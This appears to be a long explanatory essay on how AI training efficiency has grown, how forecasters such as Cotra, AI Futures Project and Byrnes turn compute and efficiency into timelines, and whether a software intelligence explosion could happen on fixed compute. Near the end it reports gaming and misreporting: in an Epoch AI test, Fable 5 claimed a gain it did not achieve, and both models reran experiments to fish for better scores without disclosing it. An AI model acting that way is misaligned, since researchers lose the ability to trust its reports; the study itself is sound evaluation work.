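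The historical data can't show how much of the gain came from better text and how much from models using text better. In Ho and colleagues' fit, most of the gain from better methods came from needing less text, but their formula can't distinguish between these two causes. Epoch AI adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse the result and attribute most of the gain to more efficient use of parameters.

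Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it made larger training runs possible by keeping gradients from growing out of control or shrinking to nothing, or chips from running out of memory. A method that lets a developer use ten times as much compute can transform the final model while adding little to efficiency, and its effect will barely show in a small experiment.

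### Retraining GPT-2

Because GPT-2 is small and well documented, hobbyists and researchers have trained equivalents of it many times. In 2019, training it cost about $43,000. By early 2026, nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, almost 600 times less.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, proposed a breakdown of that saving:

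| Source | Saving |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms, including architecture and optimizer | 5× |
| Software that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, guessed these four numbers to be consistent with the total. Excluding hardware improvements, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han's experiment happens to imply the same yearly rate.

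Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. He separates these changes from four other kinds of progress that get mixed in with them. The first lets models handle longer texts. The second makes software run well on particular chips, which can't continue forever because no chip can be more than fully used. The third is better data. The fourth includes reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which gives models new abilities and is hard to express as a saving.

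The argument conflicts with a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year, which would be a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate involves double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their computing power it can use falls from 60 to 40 percent because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Engineers then bring it back to 60. The company may call this a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods, but an outsider sees only more chips, used as well as before. However, Amodei was describing the current rate, which may be higher than the average since 2018, and he knows about methods that Anthropic hasn't published.

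A stronger objection, from commenters on Byrnes's post, is that Gundlach and colleagues never tested dozens of innovations described by DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. One is Muon, an optimizer that a commenter credited with about a twofold gain. A coauthor replied that the paper covers only innovations up to 2023. The paper could therefore explain most of the earlier trend without accounting for more recent progress.

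The NanoGPT speedrun provides more recent evidence. Entrants compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on the same dataset as fast as possible on eight chips. Each record comes with its code and training curves. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach had AI models sort the improvements by type and estimate how many operations each record took.

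The records cut training about 30-fold, nearly all of it by reducing the number of operations needed. Faster software contributed only about 1.1-fold, though the starting code was already well optimized. Changes to architecture were the largest category. Gundlach calculates a gain of 1.6-fold a year by spreading the improvement over the seven years since GPT-2, because the contest's baseline resembles GPT-2's recipe. But the contest began only in 2024, and the gain would be more than fivefold a year if measured from then. The lower rate is fairer if entrants mainly applied ideas that researchers had already worked out, and the higher rate is fairer if they invented their own.

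Better use of data might add another tenfold gain, which would bring the yearly gain to about 2.2-fold. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with fewer than 10 billion tokens, whereas OpenAI had probably used about 100 billion. However, OpenAI trained on the same text roughly ten times, while later developers mostly used fresh text. Gundlach estimates that using the same amount of better text would give only a two- to fourfold gain. Much of the apparent gain from better data may come from knowing how much text to use and how rarely to repeat it.

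### What small experiments can miss

Training Chinchilla took about 59,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in Patel and Han's experiment. Results from small runs can overstate or understate what happens at larger scale.

Some methods work only at small scale. Keller Jordan, who founded the NanoGPT speedrun, has said that some winning tricks are unlikely to help larger models. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring, since the improvements still saved a lot in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly less than in one with 124 million. But Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that looked good in small tests and failed in large ones.

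Other methods look useless until models are large. Training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have helped it little. A researcher who can run only small experiments might discard a new architecture as important as the transformer, because at that scale it could do worse than existing designs.

The benefit of better data could shrink as models grow. Junk text displaces something useful in a small model, which has little capacity, but a large model may be able to absorb the junk and still learn from the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and developers of leading models need a lot of text because they often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They might have to repeat a strictly filtered dataset dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, messier one. Patel and Han therefore think their 12-fold figure may be too high for leading models.

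None of these experiments covers post-training either. Epoch AI reports an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the training compute, although they cost more to run. The experiments also end before the unusually rapid fall in pretraining loss that OpenAI reported for 2026.

### How much of this is a better learning algorithm?

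None of the efficiency gain came from replacing backpropagation, which calculated the gradients for the LSTMs of 2012, the transformers of 2023 and the record-holding models in the speedrun.

A slightly wider definition of the learning rule includes the optimizer, which sets how far each parameter moves once the slopes are known. Gundlach and colleagues found that a better optimizer saved less than half the compute, and that Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent did not grow with scale. Even a full twofold gain would be one of the 14 doublings in the 22,000-fold total, or about 7 percent. The Muon optimizer may have added another doubling since then.

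The share of the doublings that comes from architecture and optimizers together depends on the starting date. Counted from 2012, it is 60 to 70 percent, if the extrapolation for the transformer is right. Counted from 2019, it is about a third, both in Patel and Han's experiment and in Byrnes's guesses about nanochat once hardware is left out. The rest comes from data and more efficient use of hardware.

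Architecture made a 29-fold difference even in an experiment small enough for a university to run, so the brain's wiring could explain much of a child's advantage in learning from few words.

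## What do forecasting models assume about efficiency and scale?

Hinton gave a range of 5 to 20 years without specifying a rate of progress, but forecasting models include one. Most of them estimate how much training compute a certain level of AI would take, then work out when developers will be able to afford it. Better methods reduce the compute needed, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increase how much developers can afford. The growth rates come from past data, but the compute requirement is much harder to estimate because nobody has yet trained such a system.

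### The lifetime anchor

In her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train it. When she released the report, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

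Her starting point was the brain's computing speed. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four ways of estimating it and consulted more than 30 experts. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain. One of his methods counts the signals between neurons. If 100 trillion synapses each receive about one signal a second, and reproducing each signal's effect takes ten operations, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, he got a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for this method.

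Someone who is 32 has lived for about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so the brain's computation up to that age is

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra's "lifetime anchor" is the hypothesis that training transformative AI takes about as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. She thought this estimate was much too low, because things that people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because somebody would probably have built transformative AI already if so little compute were enough. She raised the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP and gave the hypothesis a weight of only 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's guide to her report.

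### Where sample efficiency enters

The lifetime anchor assumes that AI learns from as little experience as a person does. Cotra dropped that assumption in her three neural-network anchors, which have a combined weight of 65 percent and, according to Cold Takes, the blog of her colleague Holden Karnofsky, drive most of her forecast. She built them in four steps:

1. Imagine a network that does about as much computation as a brain for each "subjective second", the amount of data a person takes in per second. For text, that is three or four words.
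2. Estimate its number of parameters from the ratio of parameters to computation in existing networks.
3. Use a scaling law to find how many training examples a network of that size needs.
4. Multiply by the "horizon length", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse.

A model trained to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, so its horizon is about one subjective second. Feedback on how well a model runs a company might take months.

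The 6ND approximation shows how much training compute depends on sample efficiency. Suppose a network has 100 trillion parameters, one for each synapse, and learns from one token per second over a 32-year life, or about 10⁹ tokens. Training it takes 6 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁹, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to the raw lifetime anchor. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, the same network needs 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens and 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2 million times as much compute, entirely because of the extra data. One token is a crude stand-in for a second of experience, but even if a second were worth a thousand tokens, the factor would still be 2,000.

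Longer horizons raise the requirement further. The table lists Cotra's anchors with their median requirements, assuming the methods of 2020.

| Anchor | Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a person, with an allowance for worse engineering | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback takes up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with slow feedback | 10³³ | 10% |
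| Medium horizon | Feedback takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback takes 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | AI must repeat the computation of all animal brains in history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all of these are far too low. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as fast as a nematode worm. The result counts only the computation in the animals' brains. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating their environment, which could take far more computation. The result may therefore not be an upper limit, though some readers treat it as one because evolution did produce human intelligence.

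### From compute to a date

Cotra then estimated how quickly these amounts would become affordable. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a million-fold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the richest country's GDP. Better methods would halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit set for each anchor. Combining all the anchors, she estimated the chance that developers could afford transformative AI at about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

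Cotra spent the least time estimating how quickly better methods halve the compute needed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her main evidence was a 2020 analysis by Hernandez and Brown of programs that classify photographs. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because it doesn't exist yet, so researchers can't work directly on improving it as they can with photograph classifiers.

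That decision mattered more than any of her assumptions about brains. Her figures imply that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten puts the actual rate since 2020 at 10.7-fold, based on Epoch AI's data. Better methods contributed a factor of 3.0 a year, compared with the roughly 1.3 she had expected, although published measurements of that factor vary widely.

GPT-3, the largest language model when Cotra was writing, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and her medium-horizon anchor was 100 billion times that. In a simplified version of her model, with growth of 3.6-fold a year, developers would reach the anchor in 2040. Correcting only the rate at which methods improve brings the date forward to 2032, and correcting the growth of compute as well brings it to 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow and gave weight to larger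 anchors.

John Crox got a similar answer when reviewing Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, and his median was 2043. With Epoch AI's growth rates, Crox got 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the method was sound, since 2030 is close to what many forecasters now expect. But this agreement is weak evidence, because those forecasters have seen the same growth rates, and the corrected model could still be wrong about the requirement.

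### What passing the lifetime anchor showed

Training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, when Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴. PaLM was far from matching an educated 32-year-old. So if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the methods of 2022 achieved less with that much computation than a brain does. Cotra was right to adjust the raw figure upward.

Google trained PaLM with about a brain's lifetime of computation, roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, but used a much smaller network and much more data. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the number of synapses in a brain, and it read 780 billion tokens. We therefore can't conclude from PaLM that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for every method. The experiment that the anchor describes, in which a brain-sized network learns from one lifetime of experience, still hasn't taken place. The brain estimate is also uncertain,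 since Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second puts a lifetime anywhere between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP.

Cotra's adjusted figure of 10²⁸ assumes 2020 methods, so it should be compared with effective compute. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, it passed 10²⁸ around the end of 2024. AI has become very useful since then, but it has not yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Either this anchor is also too low, or the effects come years after the training run.

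### Cotra's revision

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 35 percent by 2036. One reason was that her starting figure for computation per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. Her main reason was that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. Now she thought AI would only need to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could soon do the remaining tasks.

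This also changed the role of sample efficiency in her forecast. She had favored long horizons largely because she thought AI would have to learn new skills as quickly as people do. Training a model to do that seemed to require practice on many skills that each take a person a long time to learn. But a system that automates AI research doesn't need to learn quickly, because developers have huge amounts of code to train it on. She still hadn't seen much evidence that models could learn new skills efficiently.

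She said such evidence would be a model that trains on various video games and then learns to play an unfamiliar one reasonably well within a few hours. GPT-6 Astra's results on the private ARC-AGI-3 games in September 2026 come close to this. They weaken the case for very long horizons, at least for skills that a person picks up in an afternoon. They don't show the same for skills that take a person months to learn.

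### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in 2021. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thought brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we understand it less well.

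He argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the growth of computing power, but biology provides just one data point about the rest, from a process that works nothing like engineering. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second and predicted computers that fast by about 2010. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, but the human-level AI that Moravec had also predicted for about 2010 did not arrive.

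Karnofsky replied that Cotra's figures were meant as rough bounds. He argued that once developers can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, they will probably have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. He also thought the energy comparison failed, because AI improves in a regular way as compute increases and nobody has found a similar pattern for power consumption. He thought Moravec's forecast looked rather good, because most people in 1988 would have said that human-level AI was nowhere in sight, and a forecast that misses by a few decades is more accurate than that.

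Yudkowsky replied that the argument about bounds works only if the brute-force method works at all. He suspected that it didn't, and that models like GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. This was wrong, since language models kept improving long after GPT-4, and the best ones are still built around the transformer. He also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, which now looks right, though the progress came from the approach he doubted.

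His more general point has held up better. Cotra's method fixes the size of the network by analogy with the brain. The Chinchilla result showed that a network of a given size should train on more data, so it pushed her dates later, even though it made AI cheaper to train. The method therefore depends too heavily on one number, the assumed size of the network.

The anchors also range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is too wide a range to estimate the date precisely from biology alone. Astral Codex Ten notes that the estimates barely change if one keeps only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. This may be due to good judgment in choosing the weights or to luck.

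### The AI Futures Model

More recent models extrapolate from what AI can already do instead of comparing AI with the brain. The best known is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, closer to the usual idea of surpassing humans, is AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

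The model's main variable is effective compute. As it grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. Automated coding then speeds up the search for better methods, which makes effective compute grow faster. In the December 2025 version, the forecasters set the level of effective compute required for an Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. That version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because the forecasters expected AI to help less before that point.

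The time horizon is an awkward basis for a threshold because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less additional effective compute than the one before. The group assumed that each doubling takes less. If each doubling instead takes the same amount, and the December version's other settings are unchanged, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moves to 2042.

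In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. AI Futures Project gives the most weight to uplift. In the simple version, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

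months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the threshold. That requires 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from mid-2026 gives spring 2028. The table shows what happens when one estimate changes.

| Change | Months to wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift needed is 32, the full model's median | 25 |
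| Uplift doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift now is only 1.04 | 44 |

The figure of 1.04 is the low end of the estimates from a METR study. METR thought the study was biased downward because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The high estimates come from surveys of Anthropic employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, though they may overestimate how much AI helps them. So the date depends heavily on the current uplift from AI, which nobody has measured well.

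All three ways of setting the threshold gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the estimates for all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. Their record is a better test, and they calculate that AI has advanced at 70 to 90 percent of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. At 75 percent of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible and that governments don't slow it down.

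This model does not treat sample efficiency separately. The forecasters assume that progress in data keeps up with progress in methods, and one of them, Eli Lifland, makes his personal forecast somewhat later in case it doesn't. The assumption is fairly safe for coding, where programs can check answers automatically, but riskier for expert work with few examples, which the later milestone includes. The group also concedes that it is increasingly doubtful whether a single number for training compute can determine what a model can do.

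### Byrnes's brain-like forecast

Steven Byrnes makes nearly the opposite forecast in *Foom and Doom* (2025). He doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence and expects it to come from an undiscovered learning algorithm closer to the one in the human brain. He takes the brain as proof that such an algorithm exists, because people founded sciences and built industries without a greater intelligence to imitate. He thinks that once researchers find the algorithm, they will need little training compute and little further research to go from unimpressive results to superintelligence.

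On this view, the lifetime anchor was roughly right about compute, but nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, is about the nominal speed of one 2022 Nvidia H100 chip. If the learning can run in parallel, a thousand H100s could do a billion seconds' worth of brain computation in 12 days. That is 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost roughly $700,000 at 2025 prices, an amount many universities could afford. Trends in effective compute would then give little warning of when AI will surpass humans, because that would depend on when somebody finds the algorithm.

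The most direct evidence against Byrnes's forecast would be a language model, or a system that developers build from one by familiar methods, learning a job over many months and doing it as well as an expert. Astra's success with unfamiliar games is a small step in that direction. It would also count against the forecast if researchers discovered that the brain learns by something close to backpropagation and owes its advantage to a great deal of evolved structure that would take decades to copy.

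Byrnes's forecast would also look weaker if learning from little data always turned out to require a lot of compute. The best entries in the NanoGPT Slowrun contest learn from less text only by using far more compute than usual. Byrnes could fairly reply that those entries still use ordinary transformers. The forecast would look much stronger if a network that began with random parameters learned a wide range of skills on a few hundred chips, from about as much experience as a child has.

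If brain-like systems look unimpressive until shortly before they become superintelligent, both Byrnes and a skeptic would expect years without visible progress, so a lack of such results is hard to interpret. His argument is a good reason not to assume that AI is safe below a compute threshold. But for forecasting when AI will surpass people, it is much harder to use than a trend that can be shown wrong within a year.

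### A worked example

Suppose AI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as developers have today to reach some milestone. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold, and the wait is

years = log(1,000) ÷ log(4 × 3) = 2.8

| Growth in compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Wait for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.8 years |
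| 4× | None | 5.0 years |
| None | 3× | 6.3 years |
| 4× | 1.3×, about Cotra's assumption | 4.2 years |
| 4× | 10× | 1.9 years |

Even large errors in the requirement matter less when growth is fast. If the shortfall is 10,000-fold, the wait is less than a year longer. The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for the brain's speed, also a factor of 10,000, changes the forecast by 3.7 years. The same errors matter more when growth is slow. With no growth in compute, that range changes the forecast by 8.4 years.

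Compute and efficiency are probably not independent, because some methods help more at larger scale, but the table assumes that growth in one can stop without affecting the other. If a factor of 1.63 in the yearly efficiency gain comes from scale, as in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers with LSTMs, the remaining factor of 1.84 comes from new methods and data.

If compute stops growing, the gain from scale stops too. Efficiency then rises 1.84-fold a year, and the wait is 11.3 years, compared with 6.3 in the other version. If researchers stop finding better methods but compute keeps growing, the gain from scale continues. Effective compute then grows 6.5-fold a year, and the wait is 3.7 years, compared with 5.0 in the other version. The two versions give the same forecast while both trends continue, so a forecaster can't tell them apart from the overall growth rate.

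New methods may also depend on compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If AI automated research, efficiency would also depend on how capable AI already is. The requirement can change too, because the 1,000-fold shortfall applies to one way of building AI. A method that learned from a tenth of the data might reach the milestone with a network of a different size, trained on different experience. Multiplying two growth rates works reasonably well for the next year or two of a steady trend, but it is least reliable when one of the trends breaks, which is when people most want to use it.

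## Could efficiency keep rising if computing power stopped growing?

If computing power stopped growing, a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute could take 6.3 or 11.3 years, depending on how much of today's efficiency growth comes from scale. Computing power might stop growing because developers run out of money or electricity, or because governments limit it. It would also be nearly constant relative to software if AI took over AI research and improved software much faster than companies can build data centers.

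Forecasters call that last case a software intelligence explosion. AI finds better methods, the methods produce better AI, and progress accelerates on the same chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates about a 60 percent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains that other experts agree AI would speed up research but expect a lack of compute or easy discoveries to stop the acceleration. Efficiency could then still rise, but at a steady or slowing pace.

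### A method worth 1.1 times or 4 times

Some methods improve efficiency more at larger scales, so past progress is a poor guide to progress with fixed computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose the mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as compute-efficient as an ordinary model in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher measuring progress at 10²⁵ FLOP would record a fourfold gain. If compute had stayed at 10²⁰ FLOP, the same design would have improved efficiency by only 10 percent.

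This matters because many models of an explosion depend on a number that forecasters estimate from past progress:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. If r is greater than 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the difficulty. In the simplest version of the model, an r of 1.5 makes each doubling of efficiency take 21 percent less time than the one before. With an r of 0.75, each doubling takes 26 percent longer.

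Counting gains from scale as gains from research makes estimates of r too high. Davidson imagines a company that trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, using new methods. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To measure the gain on fixed chips, it should instead train a model with the 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is only 2.5-fold. An r of 1.2 based on the reported gain would then fall to about 0.9, which implies a slowdown instead of an explosion.

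The error shrinks if the company measures more often, because compute grows less between discovering a method and measuring its benefit. If new methods arrive evenly through the year, Davidson's numbers imply that r would be about 7 percent too high with quarterly comparisons and about 30 percent too high with a single yearly one. He guesses that companies measure every few months, and concludes that scale-dependence is probably not a big obstacle to an explosion.

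That is reassuring only about companies' private figures. Outsiders usually estimate progress from models released over many years, during which compute grew by a factor of thousands or millions.

### Half the speed at a fixed scale

The correction is much larger over a longer period. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the experiments that compared transformers with LSTMs to calculate that, with the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

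The two results are compatible because Davidson's example of a hypothetical company corrects for a threefold increase in compute, while the Forethought calculation goes back to 10¹⁸ FLOP, ten million times less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But even the 13-month figure depends almost entirely on the invention of the transformer, without which efficiency at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have risen far more slowly.

The original experiments may also have understated how much efficiency gains depend on scale. They treated the mixture-of-experts design as a twofold gain at every scale, but two other studies cited in the notes estimate gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, and both find that the gain grows with compute. There is less evidence about reinforcement learning, but its gains probably depend on scale too, because a model that almost never succeeds produces very few successful attempts for training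 to reinforce.

If efficiency rose more slowly when compute was fixed, limits on training runs would be more effective. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and its drafters assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the cap after five years would match one that needed 243 times as much compute at the start. If efficiency doubled every 13 months instead, the factor would be about 25.

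According to Forethought, different improvements become available at different scales of compute. Before anyone could train at 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, nobody could see the benefit of a method that helps only at that size. Each increase in compute gives researchers new improvements to look for, and if compute stopped growing, they would have to keep searching among those available at existing scales. A value of r calculated from recent years, even with quarterly comparisons, reflects a period when growing compute kept making new improvements available.

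This argument can also support the opposite conclusion. If compute stopped growing at 10²⁷ FLOP, researchers could still look for efficiency improvements that were out of reach in 2017, and those might yield much larger gains. The past rate of improvement at 10¹⁸ FLOP is weak evidence of their size.

### How far can researchers replace experiments?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI supplied a hundred times as much labor but the compute for experiments stayed the same, the increase in research would depend on how easily labor can replace experiments. More careful thought might let researchers run fewer or smaller tests, or the AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

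Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. If the price of compute halves and the company uses twice as much per researcher, σ is 1. If it uses four times as much, σ is 2, and if it uses the same amount, σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labor L in a standard formula:

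research effort = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here γ is the weight given to compute. The table sets it to one half, holds compute fixed and shows how much research effort grows when labor does. (The rows for σ = 1 and σ = 0 use the limits that the formula approaches at those values.)

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 2,550× |
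| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 100× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

If σ is 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many AI researchers there are. Efficiency would still rise, and faster than before for a while, but the acceleration would end. It could continue only if each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI. If σ is greater than 1, an explosion is possible but not certain, because ideas may become harder to find fast enough to prevent it.

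They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model gave 2.58, which implies that labor can easily replace compute. The other gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

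Of the two versions, one measures compute in FLOP and the other in experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs. This choice can change σ a lot. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth, and both the largest training run and the research compute per researcher grow 1,000-fold. Measured in FLOP, the company uses 1,000 times as much compute per researcher at a tenth of the price, so σ is 3. Measured in large experiments, each one costs 100 times as much, but each researcher still runs as many as before, so σ is 0.

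Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant whatever happens to prices, which pushes the lower estimate toward zero. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way, and a σ of 0.89 would be low enough for compute to limit an explosion.

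Whether efficiency could keep rising depends largely on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many with the same computing power. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion happens. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

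It would be difficult to keep raising efficiency if computing power stopped growing, because the benefits of some methods depend on scale and small tests can miss them. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran its own small tests. It reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

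AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the compute for running them as a possible bottleneck, along with experiment compute, training compute, human labor and data. If a company has a fixed number of chips, running more of these systems leaves less compute to test their ideas.

The NanoGPT speedrun is the clearest example of efficiency rising without more compute, because the hardware and the target loss stay the same. Between January 2025 and April 2026, entrants cut the training time by 57 percent through many small changes, none of which saved more than 8 percent. Each 1 percent improvement took roughly 16 hours of human work, and that figure hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. One leading entrant said that ideas, not compute, were the bottleneck. But this may not apply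 to a company that has to test a method at 10²⁵ FLOP, because a speedrun test takes only two minutes on eight chips.

### Can AI do the research?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, uses a model's earlier mistakes to teach it during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper describing that method, for a new method that would beat a strong existing one. It gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and blocked access to the internet.

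On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15 percent after adjusting for the method's slower training and excluding gains from repeated runs. The method seems to copy earlier work. Fable's method did not improve performance, although Fable claimed it did. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up. In its reasoning, Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

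The newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training, but they didn't match its results either. So the difficulty lies in carrying out ideas as well as having them. But Epoch AI compared two attempts with a successful human project, which most human projects with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not have matched. One task also can't show how well AI does at the many routine parts of research.

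Researchers can also measure how much AI improves a method for a given amount of money. A model's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and people would achieve the same improvement. In July 2026, researchers published results for six models. Each had started from a March speedrun record and could spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and experiments. The researchers assumed that people need $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement.

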